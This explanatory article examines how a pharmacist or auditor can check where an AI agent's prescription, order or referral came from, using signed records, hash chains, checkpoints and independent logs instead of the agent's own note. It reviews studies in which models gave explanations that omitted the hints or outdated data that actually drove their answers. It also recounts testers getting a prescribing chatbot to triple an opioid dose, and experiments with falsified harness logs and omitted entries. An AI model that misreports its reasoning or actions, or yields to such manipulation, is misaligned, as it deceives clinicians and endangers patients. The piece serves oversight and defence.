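# Checking where an AI agent's prescription, order or referral came from without relying on the agent's explanation

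## Clinical actions, their recipients and what lineage means

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that works through a task in several steps and operates other computer systems along the way. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, list its components as planning, memory, retrieval, tool use and sequential action. In a clinic, those steps can begin with a patient's record and end in a clinical action, meaning a prescription, order or referral that a recipient, such as a pharmacist, laboratory or specialist, carries out. In Utah, pilot programmes already let software renew prescriptions for real patients.

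A pharmacist who fills a physician's prescription relies on things the prescription doesn't show, such as the physician's licence, an examination that presumably took place, and someone who will answer the phone. An AI agent offers little of this, but it can leave records. An action's lineage is the chain of records and steps that links it to the data it is based on.

### From the patient's record to the order

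*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually full account of how its agent, MIRA, works. MIRA worked only with simulated patients, played by a second language model, in 574 emergency cases drawn from a Boston hospital's records.

To order a blood test, MIRA's model calls a tool and picks from a list of 246 coded laboratory tests. The tool writes the choice into a request in FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard format for exchanging data between health record systems, and sends it to the record server. The server returns the result in the same format, and the program adds it to the conversation the model uses to choose its next step. Prescribing works the same way. Each request holds references to the patient and the requester, along with dates and medical codes. A medication request adds the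 drug, dose, unit, frequency, duration and route; an imaging request adds the type of scan, the body region and optional clinical notes.

As the model fills in a request, the software blocks any option outside the valid lists, so MIRA cannot order a laboratory test that does not exist. It could still order a real test for no good reason, or prescribe a well-formed dose based on an outdated result. The researchers registered MIRA on the server as a "practitioner", the record type that stands for a physician, so a recipient who looked only at the requester's record type could not have told MIRA from a human.

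A board-certified physician reviewed MIRA's output for 56 patients. Among other things, the physician checked whether the drugs suited each patient's kidney function and found no mismatches. Of the 468 prescriptions for those patients, 97.6% had the correct numeric dose. These are good results, but judging the prescriptions required the patients' laboratory tests, histories and imaging.

Recipients normally see much less. A community pharmacist gets the patient's name and date of birth, the drug, strength, directions, quantity and prescriber, and can also check the pharmacy's own dispensing history. A laboratory gets a specimen, a test code, the patient's identifiers, the name of whoever ordered the test and sometimes a diagnosis code. A specialist gets more, since a referral usually includes a reason and a summary, and often results, though the referring side chooses which results to send.

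In *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone*, an editorial from a hospital in Costa Rica, Zavaleta-Monestel, Castro-Gamboa and Mora-Jiménez (2026) explain that a pharmacist may receive an order that agrees with the guidelines and makes pharmacological sense but is still unsafe, duplicated or wrongly timed, because the kidney function, recent laboratory results or allergy details behind it were missing or out of date. They want every AI-generated recommendation to carry a label, a time stamp and a link to the patient information available when the system produced it. Ordinary prescriptions lack such a link. They acknowledge that their wider framework is a proposal that nobody has yet tested in practice.

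### A metformin renewal

In a constructed example, an agent renews a 68-year-old woman's prescription for metformin, a common drug for type 2 diabetes, at 1,000 mg twice daily. The kidneys clear metformin from the body, so prescribers monitor kidney function by measuring creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood as the kidneys filter less. A formula converts the creatinine value into an estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), expressed in millilitres per minute per 1.73 square metres of body surface.

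Her newest creatinine result is 1.4 mg/dL, and one from fourteen months ago was 1.0. The clinic's policy, also invented for this example, allows automatic renewal only if the eGFR from the newest result is at least 45; otherwise a clinician must sign. The 2021 CKD-EPI equation, a standard formula that uses creatinine, age and sex, gives about 41 for the newest result and about 62 for the older one. A clinician must therefore sign this renewal, which would have gone through automatically on the older result.

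The pharmacist receives a request for metformin 1,000 mg twice daily. The prescription would read the same however the agent arrived at it. The agent may have used the newest kidney function result, then stopped and obtained a clinician's signature. It may also have used the older result, fetched the right result but got the arithmetic wrong, or never checked kidney function.

What can the pharmacist establish from artifacts alone, meaning records that one can examine without asking the agent? The question has three parts:

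1. Did the renewal rest on authentic source data? The creatinine value has to have come unaltered from the laboratory that first recorded it, and it has to concern this woman.
2. Did the agent stay within its permitted scope, that is, the limits on drugs, doses, patients and dates within which it may act? Here the scope includes the threshold of 45.
3. Did the renewal pass through accepted steps, operations that the recipient's policy allows and that somebody can check? Picking the newest result is such a step, and so is calculating the eGFR from it.

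The parts depend on one another. Checking whether the renewal fell within the threshold requires knowing which number the agent compared with the threshold, and that number depends on the steps.

Lineage helps establish whether an action came about in the way the responsible people agreed it should, but not whether the renewal is medically right. A physician could reasonably continue the drug at an eGFR of 41, perhaps at a lower dose, so a renewal that broke the policy might do the patient no harm. If the newest creatinine had been 1.0 and every record were in order, the compliant renewal could still be a mistake, because the woman might have fallen ill since the blood test or the clinic might have set its threshold badly. Judging the treatment takes a clinician, or at least other clinical evidence.

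### Lineage as a graph

*PROV-DM* (2013), the World Wide Web Consortium's recommended data model for describing where things came from, defines three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a laboratory result or a prescription. An activity, such as measuring creatinine or calculating an eGFR, occurs over a period of time and acts upon or with entities. An agent, in PROV's sense, "bears some form of responsibility" for an activity, an entity or what another agent does.

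The word "agent" can be confusing here because PROV uses it for people, organisations and running software. An AI agent is therefore a PROV agent, so *PROV-AGENT* (2025), a version of the model for AI workflows, could build on the existing class. The laboratory and the clinic are PROV agents too. "Responsible party" is a clearer name for the whole class.

With a dot for each entity, activity and responsible party, and an arrow for each relation, lineage becomes a graph. PROV's arrows point back in time, from a product towards its origins. Part of the graph for the metformin renewal, in the version where everything went properly, would look like this:

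```
renewal            wasGeneratedBy     agent's run
agent's run        used               creatinine result, 1.4
eGFR of 41         wasDerivedFrom     creatinine result, 1.4
creatinine result  wasAttributedTo    laboratory
agent's run        wasAssociatedWith  AI agent
AI agent           actedOnBehalfOf    clinic
```

The final line records a delegation. Under W3C's definition, the party that delegates keeps some responsibility for the outcome, so the clinic stays in the graph when it hands the work to software. The graph can also include the clinic's renewal policy, because PROV treats a set of intended steps as an entity, called a "plan", that somebody can later compare with what happened.

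Derivation is the relation that matters most to the pharmacist and the hardest to establish. In W3C's example, a painter mixes some paint but never puts it on the canvas. The painting session used the paint and then produced the painting, yet the painting does not derive from that paint. Derivation therefore requires use followed by production, but that sequence is not enough to prove it. If the agent's run opened both creatinine results, a truthful record would show that the run used 1.4 and 1.0 and produced a renewal, but not which value went into the eGFR. PROV does not specify how to decide when a derivation holds, so a derivation arrow is an assertion by whoever drew it.

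Even a correct arrow may show only that something influenced a decision, not that it supported the decision. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 71 works relevant to tracing what agents do, makes this distinction with the example of a false item in an agent's memory, which can cause an action while supporting nothing. An agent that had stored "kidney function normal" after the older test might renew the prescription on that basis, and a faithful graph would show the stored note leading to the renewal. *A2A-CaseVerify* (Alshammari and Bahsi, 2026) uses a stricter rule, drawing an arrow only where one event is required evidence for the next. For example, a doctor's order is required evidence for a laboratory result, and the result is required evidence for an insurance claim. The software rejects even a well-formed claim if a link is missing from the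 evidence bundle, the set of artifacts preserved for later checking.

### Hashes, signatures and keys

Anyone can draw a false graph. Wang and colleagues found little reporting of tamper-protected traces in the works they reviewed. The usual protection is cryptographic and starts with a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short, fixed-length string called a hash or digest. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US federal standard in this area, relies on hash functions for which nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a digest chosen in advance, or two different inputs with the same digest. Changing 1.4 to 1.0 in a laboratory report produces a completely different digest.

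A pharmacist who holds the original digest can therefore tell whether the report has changed. But a person able to swap the report can often swap a digest stored beside it, so the digest needs protection too. A digital signature provides it. The laboratory has a pair of linked keys, a private one that it keeps secret and a public one that it can give to anybody. To sign a report *m*, most schemes compute its digest H(*m*) and combine that with the private key:

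s = Sign(private key, H(*m*))

The recipient's software takes the report, the signature *s* and the laboratory's public key, computes the digest afresh and runs a test:

Verify(public key, H(*m*), s) = true or false

According to NIST's overview page *Digital Signatures*, a digital signature provides assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that the information has not changed since. The mathematical test alone cannot establish who signed. In NIST's example, anyone can generate a pair of keys, sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States, and the signature will pass the test. NIST therefore distinguishes "verification", the mathematical test, from "validation", which also requires assurance that the public key is mathematically sound, that it belongs to the claimed signatory and that the signatory possesses the private key. The link between a public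 key and its owner usually comes from a certificate, a statement signed by a certification authority that the parties trust. If the private key leaks, a thief can produce signatures that pass all of these checks.

Even when the keys are properly managed, a signature on the creatinine report does not show that the result is correct or current. The laboratory may have tested the wrong tube of blood. The fourteen-month-old report with the value 1.0 may still pass, because its signature stays valid when the result is out of date and does not show whether a newer result exists. The renewal may also be signed, with a key that the agent's operator controls. That signature would identify the operator's system as the origin, but would not show that the clinic had permitted the renewal.

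The mathematics behind digital signatures can also weaken. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement does not name the affected algorithms. It describes no immediate threat to the public and exempts NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers and include two signature schemes approved in 2024. Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography faster (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Little changes for a prescription that a pharmacist checks the same day it is signed. Records kept for years in case of a dispute are more exposed,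 because once somebody can forge signatures under an old scheme, a signature that passes verification no longer proves who made it.

### The records a renewal could leave

The metformin renewal could leave many artifacts, including a grant and an attestation. A grant is a record, issued by someone other than the agent, that permits a specified action. An attestation is a named party's signed statement, tied to one action and one period, that a particular condition holds.

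| Artifact | Likely issuer | What it would contain |
|---|---|---|
| The renewal | Agent's operator | Drug, dose, patient, requester, date, perhaps a signature |
| Newest creatinine result | Laboratory | 1.4 mg/dL, patient identifiers, time of collection, perhaps a signature |
| Older creatinine result | Laboratory | 1.0 mg/dL, with the same particulars |
| Existing prescription | Original prescriber | The drug and dose up for renewal, and the remaining refills |
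| Renewal policy | Clinic | The threshold of 45, the rule about the newest result, version and date |
| Grant | Clinic | Permission for this agent to renew certain drugs, with limits |
| Retrieval record | Clinic's record system | Which results the agent requested and received, and when |
| eGFR calculation | Agent's operator or a separate calculator | Creatinine, age, sex, formula and output |
| Clinician's attestation | A named clinician | A signed statement of having reviewed and approved this renewal |
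| Audit log | Agent's operator | Time-ordered entries from the agent's run |

If neither the agent nor its operator controlled the system that wrote the retrieval record, it would be an independent record of what the agent received. The agent might also attach a note explaining why it renewed the drug. The pharmacist has only the renewal and possibly that note. The laboratory, the clinic and the operator hold any other records, some of which may never have been created.

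## Why the agent's own explanation is not evidence

Suppose the metformin renewal reaches the pharmacist with a note from the agent: "Newest creatinine reviewed, clinician approved, metformin continued because her diabetes is well controlled." The note is a reasoning narrative, which is any account an agent gives of why it acted. A reasoning trace, the text that many models produce while working toward an answer, is also a reasoning narrative. The note touches on everything the pharmacist wanted to know and takes five seconds to read.

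The argument against relying on it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The narrative comes from the system whose conduct is in question.
2. The reasons in the narrative can differ from what determined the action.
3. A recipient who has only the narrative cannot tell a faithful account from an unfaithful one.
4. The narrative therefore adds only those claims that the recipient can check elsewhere.

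Few people would dispute that the same model usually writes both the renewal and the note. If it mistook the fourteen-month-old creatinine result for the newest one, the note will probably repeat the mistake. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, call this correlated failure and treat both outputs as untrusted. But a self-interested source can still provide some evidence. Courts hear testimony from defendants, and a physician's account of a decision has some value as evidence. The argument therefore depends mostly on the other two premises, which researchers can test.

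### Stated reasons and actual causes

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors behind an output and correctly describes how they relate. For chain-of-thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer, they want each step to matter to the conclusion, the conclusion to depend on the steps, and no critical cause to be left out. They also want the reasoning to be sound, but are less strict about this because a model may really have reasoned badly. If a stored line reading "kidney function normal" had prompted the metformin renewal, a note that left it out would be unfaithful even if every sentence in the note were true. A faithful note can also describe a bad renewal, for instance by accurately reporting that the agent used last year's result.

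To test whether an explanation is faithful, researchers usually change something in the input, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the explanation mentions the change. Barez and colleagues recount the early experiments. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues put the right answer to multiple-choice questions in the same position every time. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that position even when it was wrong. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the explanations never mentioned the ordering. In 2025 Chen and colleagues put an answer into the prompt as a hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Lindsey and colleagues examined Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal computation as it added 36 and 59. The model partly used something like a lookup table, but it described carrying digits the way schoolchildren do.

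Medical questions give similar results. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all 2025 models that have since been replaced, on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. Each model gave up to five reasoning steps and quoted the part of the question behind each one. When the researchers blanked out the text behind one step at a time and asked again, the answer changed for only about 10% of the steps. When they added a hint that named a wrong answer, the models chose that answer in 74% to 85% of cases, and accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint. Claude mentioned it in 51% of cases but followed it about as often as the others. Fixing the position of the right answer, which had misled models in 2023, barely affected these three.

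The 10% figure is weaker evidence than the hint result. Several findings in a patient's case often point the same way, so removing one may not change the answer even if the model used them all.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) ran a similar deletion test on 150 questions with six models, five of which anyone can download. Each model listed clinical concepts as reasons for its answer, and the researchers removed them from the question one by one. Only 23.3% of the removals changed the answer. The share was lower when the original answer was right (21.2%) than when it was wrong (39.8%), perhaps because there are more ways to reach the right answer in easy cases. The researchers also reworded the questions while keeping the clinical content. For three of the six models, rewording changed the answer at least as often as removing a concept the model had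 listed.

Some newer results are better. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that twelve open-weight reasoning models mentioned the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases in which it had influenced them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, compared with about 39% in the 2025 experiment, so the result seems to depend a good deal on which hints are used and how responses are scored.

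Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests overstate the problem. Any short account of a large computation leaves things out, so an omitted hint may show only that the account is incomplete. Many explanations that failed the hint test passed other tests, including more than half of them for some models. When allowed more computation, models mentioned the hint up to 90% of the time in some settings. Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that every chain of thought is faithful. The distinction between an unfaithful explanation and an incomplete one also matters less to a pharmacist than to a researcher. If the agent relied on an outdated result and the note leaves that out, the pharmacist lacks the most important fact in either case.

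Developers can probably train models to disclose more of what influenced their answers. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), researchers trained a model on arithmetic problems with hints that were correct 75% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model increasingly followed wrong hints but rarely mentioned them. Each of four changes to the training made it mention them much more often.

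### What the recipient can tell from the text

All of these findings required access to the model, because researchers had to change its input or training and then check the results. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of ways to grade clinical reasoning, recommends testing faithfulness by making such changes rather than scoring it from the output alone. A pharmacist has only one note for one patient and cannot rerun the agent with a different creatinine value.

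A ratio expresses how much the note is worth:

P(this note | sound renewal) / P(this note | faulty renewal)

If the agent would write the same reassuring note whether or not a renewal was sound, the note is not evidence. Suppose one renewal in ten relied on something it should not have, and the agent never reports a bad input when there was none. If it mentions the bad inputs it did use 90% of the time, a note that mentions none lowers the chance of a fault from 10% to about 1%. If it mentions them 40% of the time, the chance falls to about 6%, and if it never mentions them, the chance stays at 10%. The first two rates are close to the highest and lowest in *Lie to Me*, and zero is close to what Afolabi and colleagues found for ChatGPT and Gemini. The pharmacist does not know which rate applies to this agent, and rates measured on exam questions with planted hints may not apply to renewals.

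Consistent answers do not show that a model's stated reasons led to its answer. Bolla and colleagues found that the more consistently a model gave the same answer, the fewer of its cited concepts tended to affect that answer (a rank correlation of −0.466). Asking a second model does little to confirm the first model's reasons, because pairs of models agreed on the answer 81% of the time but shared only about 9% of the concepts they cited.

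*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on whether clinical training helps people judge an agent's explanation. Three physicians reviewed 315 cases involving images, drawn from examinations, textbooks and similar sources. For each case, they compared two reasoning traces from OpenAI's o3, one produced with tools such as literature search and clinical calculators and one without, and they did not know which was which. They preferred the tool-using trace in 84.1% of cases. The most common reason was that it cited literature and guidelines, which they gave for 119 of the 265 preferred traces.

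Yet only 110 of the tool-using model's 315 final decisions (34.9%) were correct, so at least 155 of the 265 preferred traces led to a wrong decision. The physicians were judging which trace was more coherent, better grounded and clearer, and the better of two traces on those criteria can still lead to a wrong decision.

The physicians also ranked the final decisions of three models by how willing they were to adopt them. They put the tool-using model first in 105 of the 110 cases where it was right, but also in 49 of the 205 where it was wrong (23.9%). Nearly a third of its first-place rankings were for wrong decisions. Ranking a decision first only means preferring it to the other two, so the physicians might not have acted on all 49. Another language model scored correctness by comparing each decision with a reference answer. Yan and colleagues used o3, a 2025 model, because newer models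 hid their tool calls from users, so a recipient today might not see the tool calls at all.

Researchers who build medical AI often treat a model's stated reasoning as an account of how the model works. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought from 2024 and 2025. Of the 35 medical papers, 14 relied on the stated reasoning being faithful for part of their method or safety case.

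### The Doctronic chatbot

An agent's narrative can also be wrong because someone deliberately corrupted it. In January 2026 the security company Mindgard tested the public chatbot of Doctronic, whose software renews prescriptions in one of the Utah pilots. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* reports that the testers got the chatbot to triple a dose of OxyContin, an opioid painkiller. It adds that a malicious user could influence refill recommendations or medical summaries within a session. A clinician who read such a summary might notice nothing wrong except the dose.

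Doctronic's co-chief executive, Matt Pavelle, replied that the company's programmes exclude controlled substances such as OxyContin, whatever appears in a conversation or a generated note. In MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah’s Rx Refill Bot*, he said the testers had got a chatbot to produce unsafe text, but "that text doesn't authorize a prescription". He said the Utah system takes drugs from the patient's medical records, can only renew what somebody has already prescribed, and checks doses against outside databases. Utah's AI policy office agreed that the findings did not reflect the system in the pilot. Mindgard's founder said his company could neither prove nor disprove that a separate version existed.

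If Pavelle is right, the weakness did not expose patients in the pilot to a tripled opioid dose. His defence depends on controls outside the text, such as the exclusion list, the prescription records and the dose checks. A recipient would need records from those controls to confirm his defence.

### Turning a rationale into claims that a server can check

Parts of the agent's explanation can still be useful if outside records can confirm them. The laboratory can confirm the newest creatinine value in the metformin note, and a signed attestation from the clinician can confirm the approval. The agent also wrote that it renewed the drug "because her diabetes is well controlled." Her blood sugar results can show whether her diabetes is well controlled, but no outside record can show that this was why the agent renewed the drug.

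Zhu and Wang's system relies only on the parts of an agent's explanation that can be checked. The agent fills in a form with fixed fields each time it requests to use a tool, and a server compares the entries with facts it holds independently.

| Field | What the agent declares | What the server compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The purpose of the request | A record of what the user asked for |
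| Tool | The tool it has chosen | A registry of tools and the permitted choices |
| Policy basis | The rules and permissions it relies on | The current policy |
| Expected effect | The operation, target, limits and destination | The actual request and the limits of the user's intent |
| Risk | How serious the action is | The server's own rating |
| Uncertainty | Any ambiguity or missing evidence | Nothing, but declaring high uncertainty sends the request to review |
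| Context | Any untrusted material the agent had in view | The server's record of that material |
| Evidence | Digests of the intent, policy and request records | The current digests |

The check has three possible outcomes: allow, review and deny. A contradiction on an important fact, such as the wrong target or an amount over the limit, leads to denial. Doubt, missing evidence or an understated risk sends the request to a person. The server allows a request only if everything matches and the action is not high-risk. For amounts, the rule is:

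amount requested ≤ amount declared ≤ amount permitted

Applied to metformin, a request for 2,550 mg a day with a declared maximum of 2,000 would fail, however well the accompanying text justified it. The server then combines the check with its ordinary controls:

final outcome = strictest of (authorisation, claim check, controls on effects)

A good explanation can therefore never loosen a restriction, while a bad one can tighten it.

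Zhu and Wang wrote 136 non-medical test scenarios about tasks such as creating an expense or deleting a record. In 96, a hard contradiction required denial, and the full check denied them all. When the check accepted any non-empty justification, 60 of the 96 got through. When the software checked only the form's structure, 55 got through. The researchers derived the expected outcomes from the software's own rules, so the perfect score shows that the software follows those rules.

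The results were weaker when language models had to fill in the form. Four models on NVIDIA's hosting service produced the expected outcome in 71 of 96 first attempts, 66 of 96 after feedback, and 19 of 32 when they had to repair a form with a planted error. Two of the models succeeded in all 24 of their first attempts. Nemotron 3 Nano, a smaller model, succeeded in only 7, largely because its output did not fit the format, and DeepSeek V4 Flash lost 8 of its 24 to service failures. The errors in these tests caused delays and extra reviews, but none of the 64 attempts that called for denial ended in permission.

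For the metformin renewal, the tested version would miss the most important fact because its evidence field covers the intent, the policy and the request, but not laboratory results. A clinic would have to add a creatinine field and compare it with the laboratory's newest record. The check also runs before the action leaves the server, so the pharmacist would benefit directly only if the server passed on a record of the check's result, and would still have to trust whoever ran the server.

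*Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a separate program that sits between the agent and its tools and holds the signing key. It signs a receipt for each tool call, recording the inputs, a digest of the output and whether the call succeeded. The software has no function for signing what the model writes about its own work. A hurried reader might take a signature on the metformin note, for example, as proof of its contents. The agent's long-term memory accepts only signed entries, and in tests it rejected all 50 attempts to store unsigned narration.

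Another component scans the agent's replies for claims of completed actions, such as "I have sent the renewal", and looks for a matching receipt. In 60 live runs it caught 25 of 26 unsupported replies but also flagged 13 of the 34 sound ones. It checks only claims about actions that change something outside the agent, so "Newest creatinine reviewed", which describes reading, would probably pass without a receipt.

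### Reviewers, clinicians' notes and US law

Reviewers often find errors in AI output by reading the explanation, which can help them decide where to look. The physicians in Yan and colleagues' study rejected 50 of the tool-using traces, mostly for circular reasoning or misapplied evidence, and ranked 49 of the 50 resulting decisions second or third. Barez and colleagues likewise want to keep chain-of-thought for communication and monitoring. If the metformin note had read "creatinine 1.0, last year", the pharmacist would have had good reason to stop and call the clinic. A note without such a warning is much weaker evidence that the renewal is sound.

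Clinicians' notes are also self-reports, and people misremember or tidy up their reasons, so the same standard should apply to both. A physician's line "creatinine reviewed" does not prove that the physician opened the result, and an investigator would look for the access record. But physicians' notes are often the source data for observations recorded nowhere else, such as a swollen ankle or what the patient said about side effects. An agent that only reads existing records has no such observations to contribute. A physician may also face consequences for a false entry, which gives the recipient a person to hold responsible, though it does not give physicians better insight into their own minds.

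US law can seem to support relying on explanations. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The fourth requires that the software be intended to let a health professional "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, and so not rely primarily on them. The January 2026 revision of the guidance did not change the conditions in the statute, as officials explained at a town hall in March (FDA, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026).

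The basis of a recommendation differs from the model's account of its reasoning. The FDA recommends that developers identify the required inputs and the sources, describe in plain language how they built and validated the software, and point out missing or corrupted data. It adds that professionals benefit from seeing how the logic applied to the patient, such as how her data match a guideline's criteria. For the metformin renewal, that would mean showing the creatinine value and its date, the eGFR formula, the threshold of 45 and a warning if an expected result was missing. A professional can check each of these against something other than the model's prose. The faithfulness experiments give reason to doubt a model's own description of the logic.

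The exemption covers only software that supports a professional's judgement. Software that issues a specific treatment directive fails criterion 3, although the FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. An agent that sends a renewal straight to a pharmacy without a clinician's decision does not appear to be decision support. The FDA also considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails criterion 4, because the professional is unlikely to have time for an independent review. It warns that urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion.

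The guidance is not binding, and the FDA is still working out its approach to generative AI. On 18 August 2026, it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments (FDA, 2026). In November, Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, providers and device companies had sent in hundreds of comments.

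## What an audit log proves and what it leaves open

If the agent's note is not evidence, the pharmacist might ask the operator for the audit log, the time-ordered record of the agent's run. For the metformin renewal, it could look like this:

```
09:14:02  read newest creatinine: 1.4 mg/dL
09:14:03  calculated eGFR: 41
09:14:05  requested clinician's signature
09:31:40  clinician signed
09:31:42  sent renewal: metformin 1,000 mg twice daily
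```

The log seems more reliable than the note because ordinary software wrote each line during the run, and the language model had no chance to revise the record afterwards. But people use logs to settle several different questions, and a log is much better evidence for some than for others.

| Question | What could be wrong with the metformin log | What would help to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Has anyone altered or deleted an entry? | After a complaint, somebody changes 1.0 to 1.4 | A hash chain and a checkpoint held elsewhere |
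| Did the software leave an event out? | The agent sent another renewal that the software never logged | A record kept by someone else, covering every renewal |
| Is each entry true? | The software logged a signature that nobody gave | The clinician's own signed attestation |
| Did the clinic permit the action? | The agent's permission had expired | A grant from the clinic |
| Did the recorded inputs lead to the action? | The agent read 1.4 but used 1.0 in the formula | Repeating the calculation from the recorded inputs |

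Vendors often advertise "tamper-proof" logs. The cryptography behind that phrase deals only with alteration and deletion.

### Hash chains, Merkle trees and checkpoints

A draft specification posted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, describes a simple hash chain. In Sahu (2026), in *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents*, each entry is one line of text that gives the action, its details, whether it succeeded and the time, along with a signature and the signer's public key. Every line after the first also contains the digest of the line before it:

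line *n* = action *n* + H(line *n* − 1) + signature

Suppose somebody changes 1.4 to 1.0 in the first line of the metformin log. The signature on that line fails, and its digest no longer matches the one stored in the second line. Correcting the stored digest breaks the second line's signature and changes its digest too, so every later line would also have to be corrected and signed again. Nobody can do that without the signing key. To verify the log, software checks each signature and stored digest, and compares the public key with one obtained through a separate channel. It needs no network connection.

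But the operator usually has the signing key, so it can edit the first line, recompute everything after it and sign the result, and the new chain will pass verification. It can also cut lines off the end, since a shorter chain is still valid. Sahu's draft acknowledges both problems.

To remedy this, the operator periodically gives an outside party a checkpoint, which consists of the number of entries so far and the latest digest. If the clinic holds a checkpoint from 10:00 with five entries and a particular digest, any later version of the log must reproduce that digest at the fifth entry. The operator can still rewrite entries added since the last checkpoint. Sahu leaves checkpoints optional because some systems that would use the format can't reach an outside service.

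Checking one entry in a long chain can mean reading thousands of others, many of them about other patients. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining digests in pairs. With four entries:

h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂)  
h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄)  
root = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

Here h₁ is the digest of the first entry, and so on. To show that entry 3 is in the log, the log's operator supplies the entry, h₄ and h₁₂. The pharmacist's software computes h₃, then h₃₄, then the root, and compares it with the published root. For a log of a million entries, this inclusion proof takes about 20 digests, and the pharmacist sees nobody else's data. A similar proof shows that a newer root extends an older one without changing earlier entries. Independent witnesses can sign each root so that the operator cannot show different versions to different people. Public logs of website certificates use the same kind of tree.

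An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log, but not that the entry is true. There is no equivalent proof that would reveal events nobody logged.

### A missing entry leaves the log valid

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves this weakness and works out what an auditor would need instead. Here, a claim is auditable if the required records can be obtained and four things are fixed before anyone looks at the evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, which records are required and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

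"A clinician signs every renewal that needs a signature" does not qualify. An auditable version could be:

- **Policy:** version 3 of the clinic's renewal policy, with its threshold of 45 and its rule about the newest result.
- **Actions and period:** every metformin renewal the agent sent in November 2026.
- **Records:** the renewals, as listed by the network that carried them; creatinine results from the laboratory; clinicians' signatures from a signing service outside the operator's control.
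- **Decision rule:** one of three verdicts.

The claim is *contradicted* if the records show that even one renewal broke the policy. It is *supported* if evidence shows that the records cover every renewal and that every renewal complied. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the missing record.

Suppose the agent sends 200 renewals in November, all compliant, and the operator logs them all. Now suppose it also sends a 201st, without a clinician's signature, for a patient with an eGFR of 41, and the operator leaves that one out of the log. The log is the same in both cases, and every signature, hash chain and checkpoint passes. A rule that uses only the log must therefore return the same verdict for both. The only sound verdict is "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong if the extra renewal exists and "contradicted" would be wrong if it doesn't.

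The proof uses little mathematics and is hard to dispute. It assumes that the operator may omit actions but never invents them, and that outside parties accurately record what passes through their systems. Both assumptions are optimistic. The operator's log would be even weaker evidence if it also contained invented entries, and a careless outside party could make its own records unreliable.

Zhao derives three necessary conditions for supporting a claim of this kind. Independent evidence must rule out unrecorded violations. If the policy requires approval, independent records must show that a person approved the particular action with its details, such as the drug and dose. The auditor must also test completeness separately from integrity, because an unaltered log can still be incomplete. Meeting all three conditions may not be enough if an action can bypass every recorded route.

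According to Zhao, a September 2026 IETF draft on agent identity requires logs to include the action requested but doesn't require details such as its recipient. An entry reading "sent prescription" could meet that requirement without naming the drug, dose or patient.

Contradicting a claim takes less evidence than supporting it. One unsigned renewal below the threshold is enough if the signing service's records for the period are complete. If they are incomplete, the renewal may have been signed and the record of the signature may be missing. In one of Zhao's constructed examples, a firm's signed log passes verification and lists three emails, but the mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. The verdict on the fourth email is undecidable, because a person may have sent it from the same account. A clinic that let an agent prescribe under a physician's login would create the same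 problem.

### An experiment with false logs

Zhao's examples are invented, and the chapter does not test the method. For experimental evidence it cites a preprint, *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026). *Hearsay* studied harnesses, the programs that run an agent's tools and usually write its log. The agents in its experiments did programming tasks lasting up to seven minutes.

The researchers added a hash chain to the log of one harness, aider, and made the harness falsify the log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, but a second log, written by a process outside the harness, exposed every falsification.

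The hash chain was bound to fail because it covered the false entries from the start. Harder tests are more informative about the outside log, which recorded every message between the harness and the model, every process started and every file changed. Software then compared the two logs, treating entries found only in the outside log as possible omissions and entries found only in the harness's log as possible fabrications.

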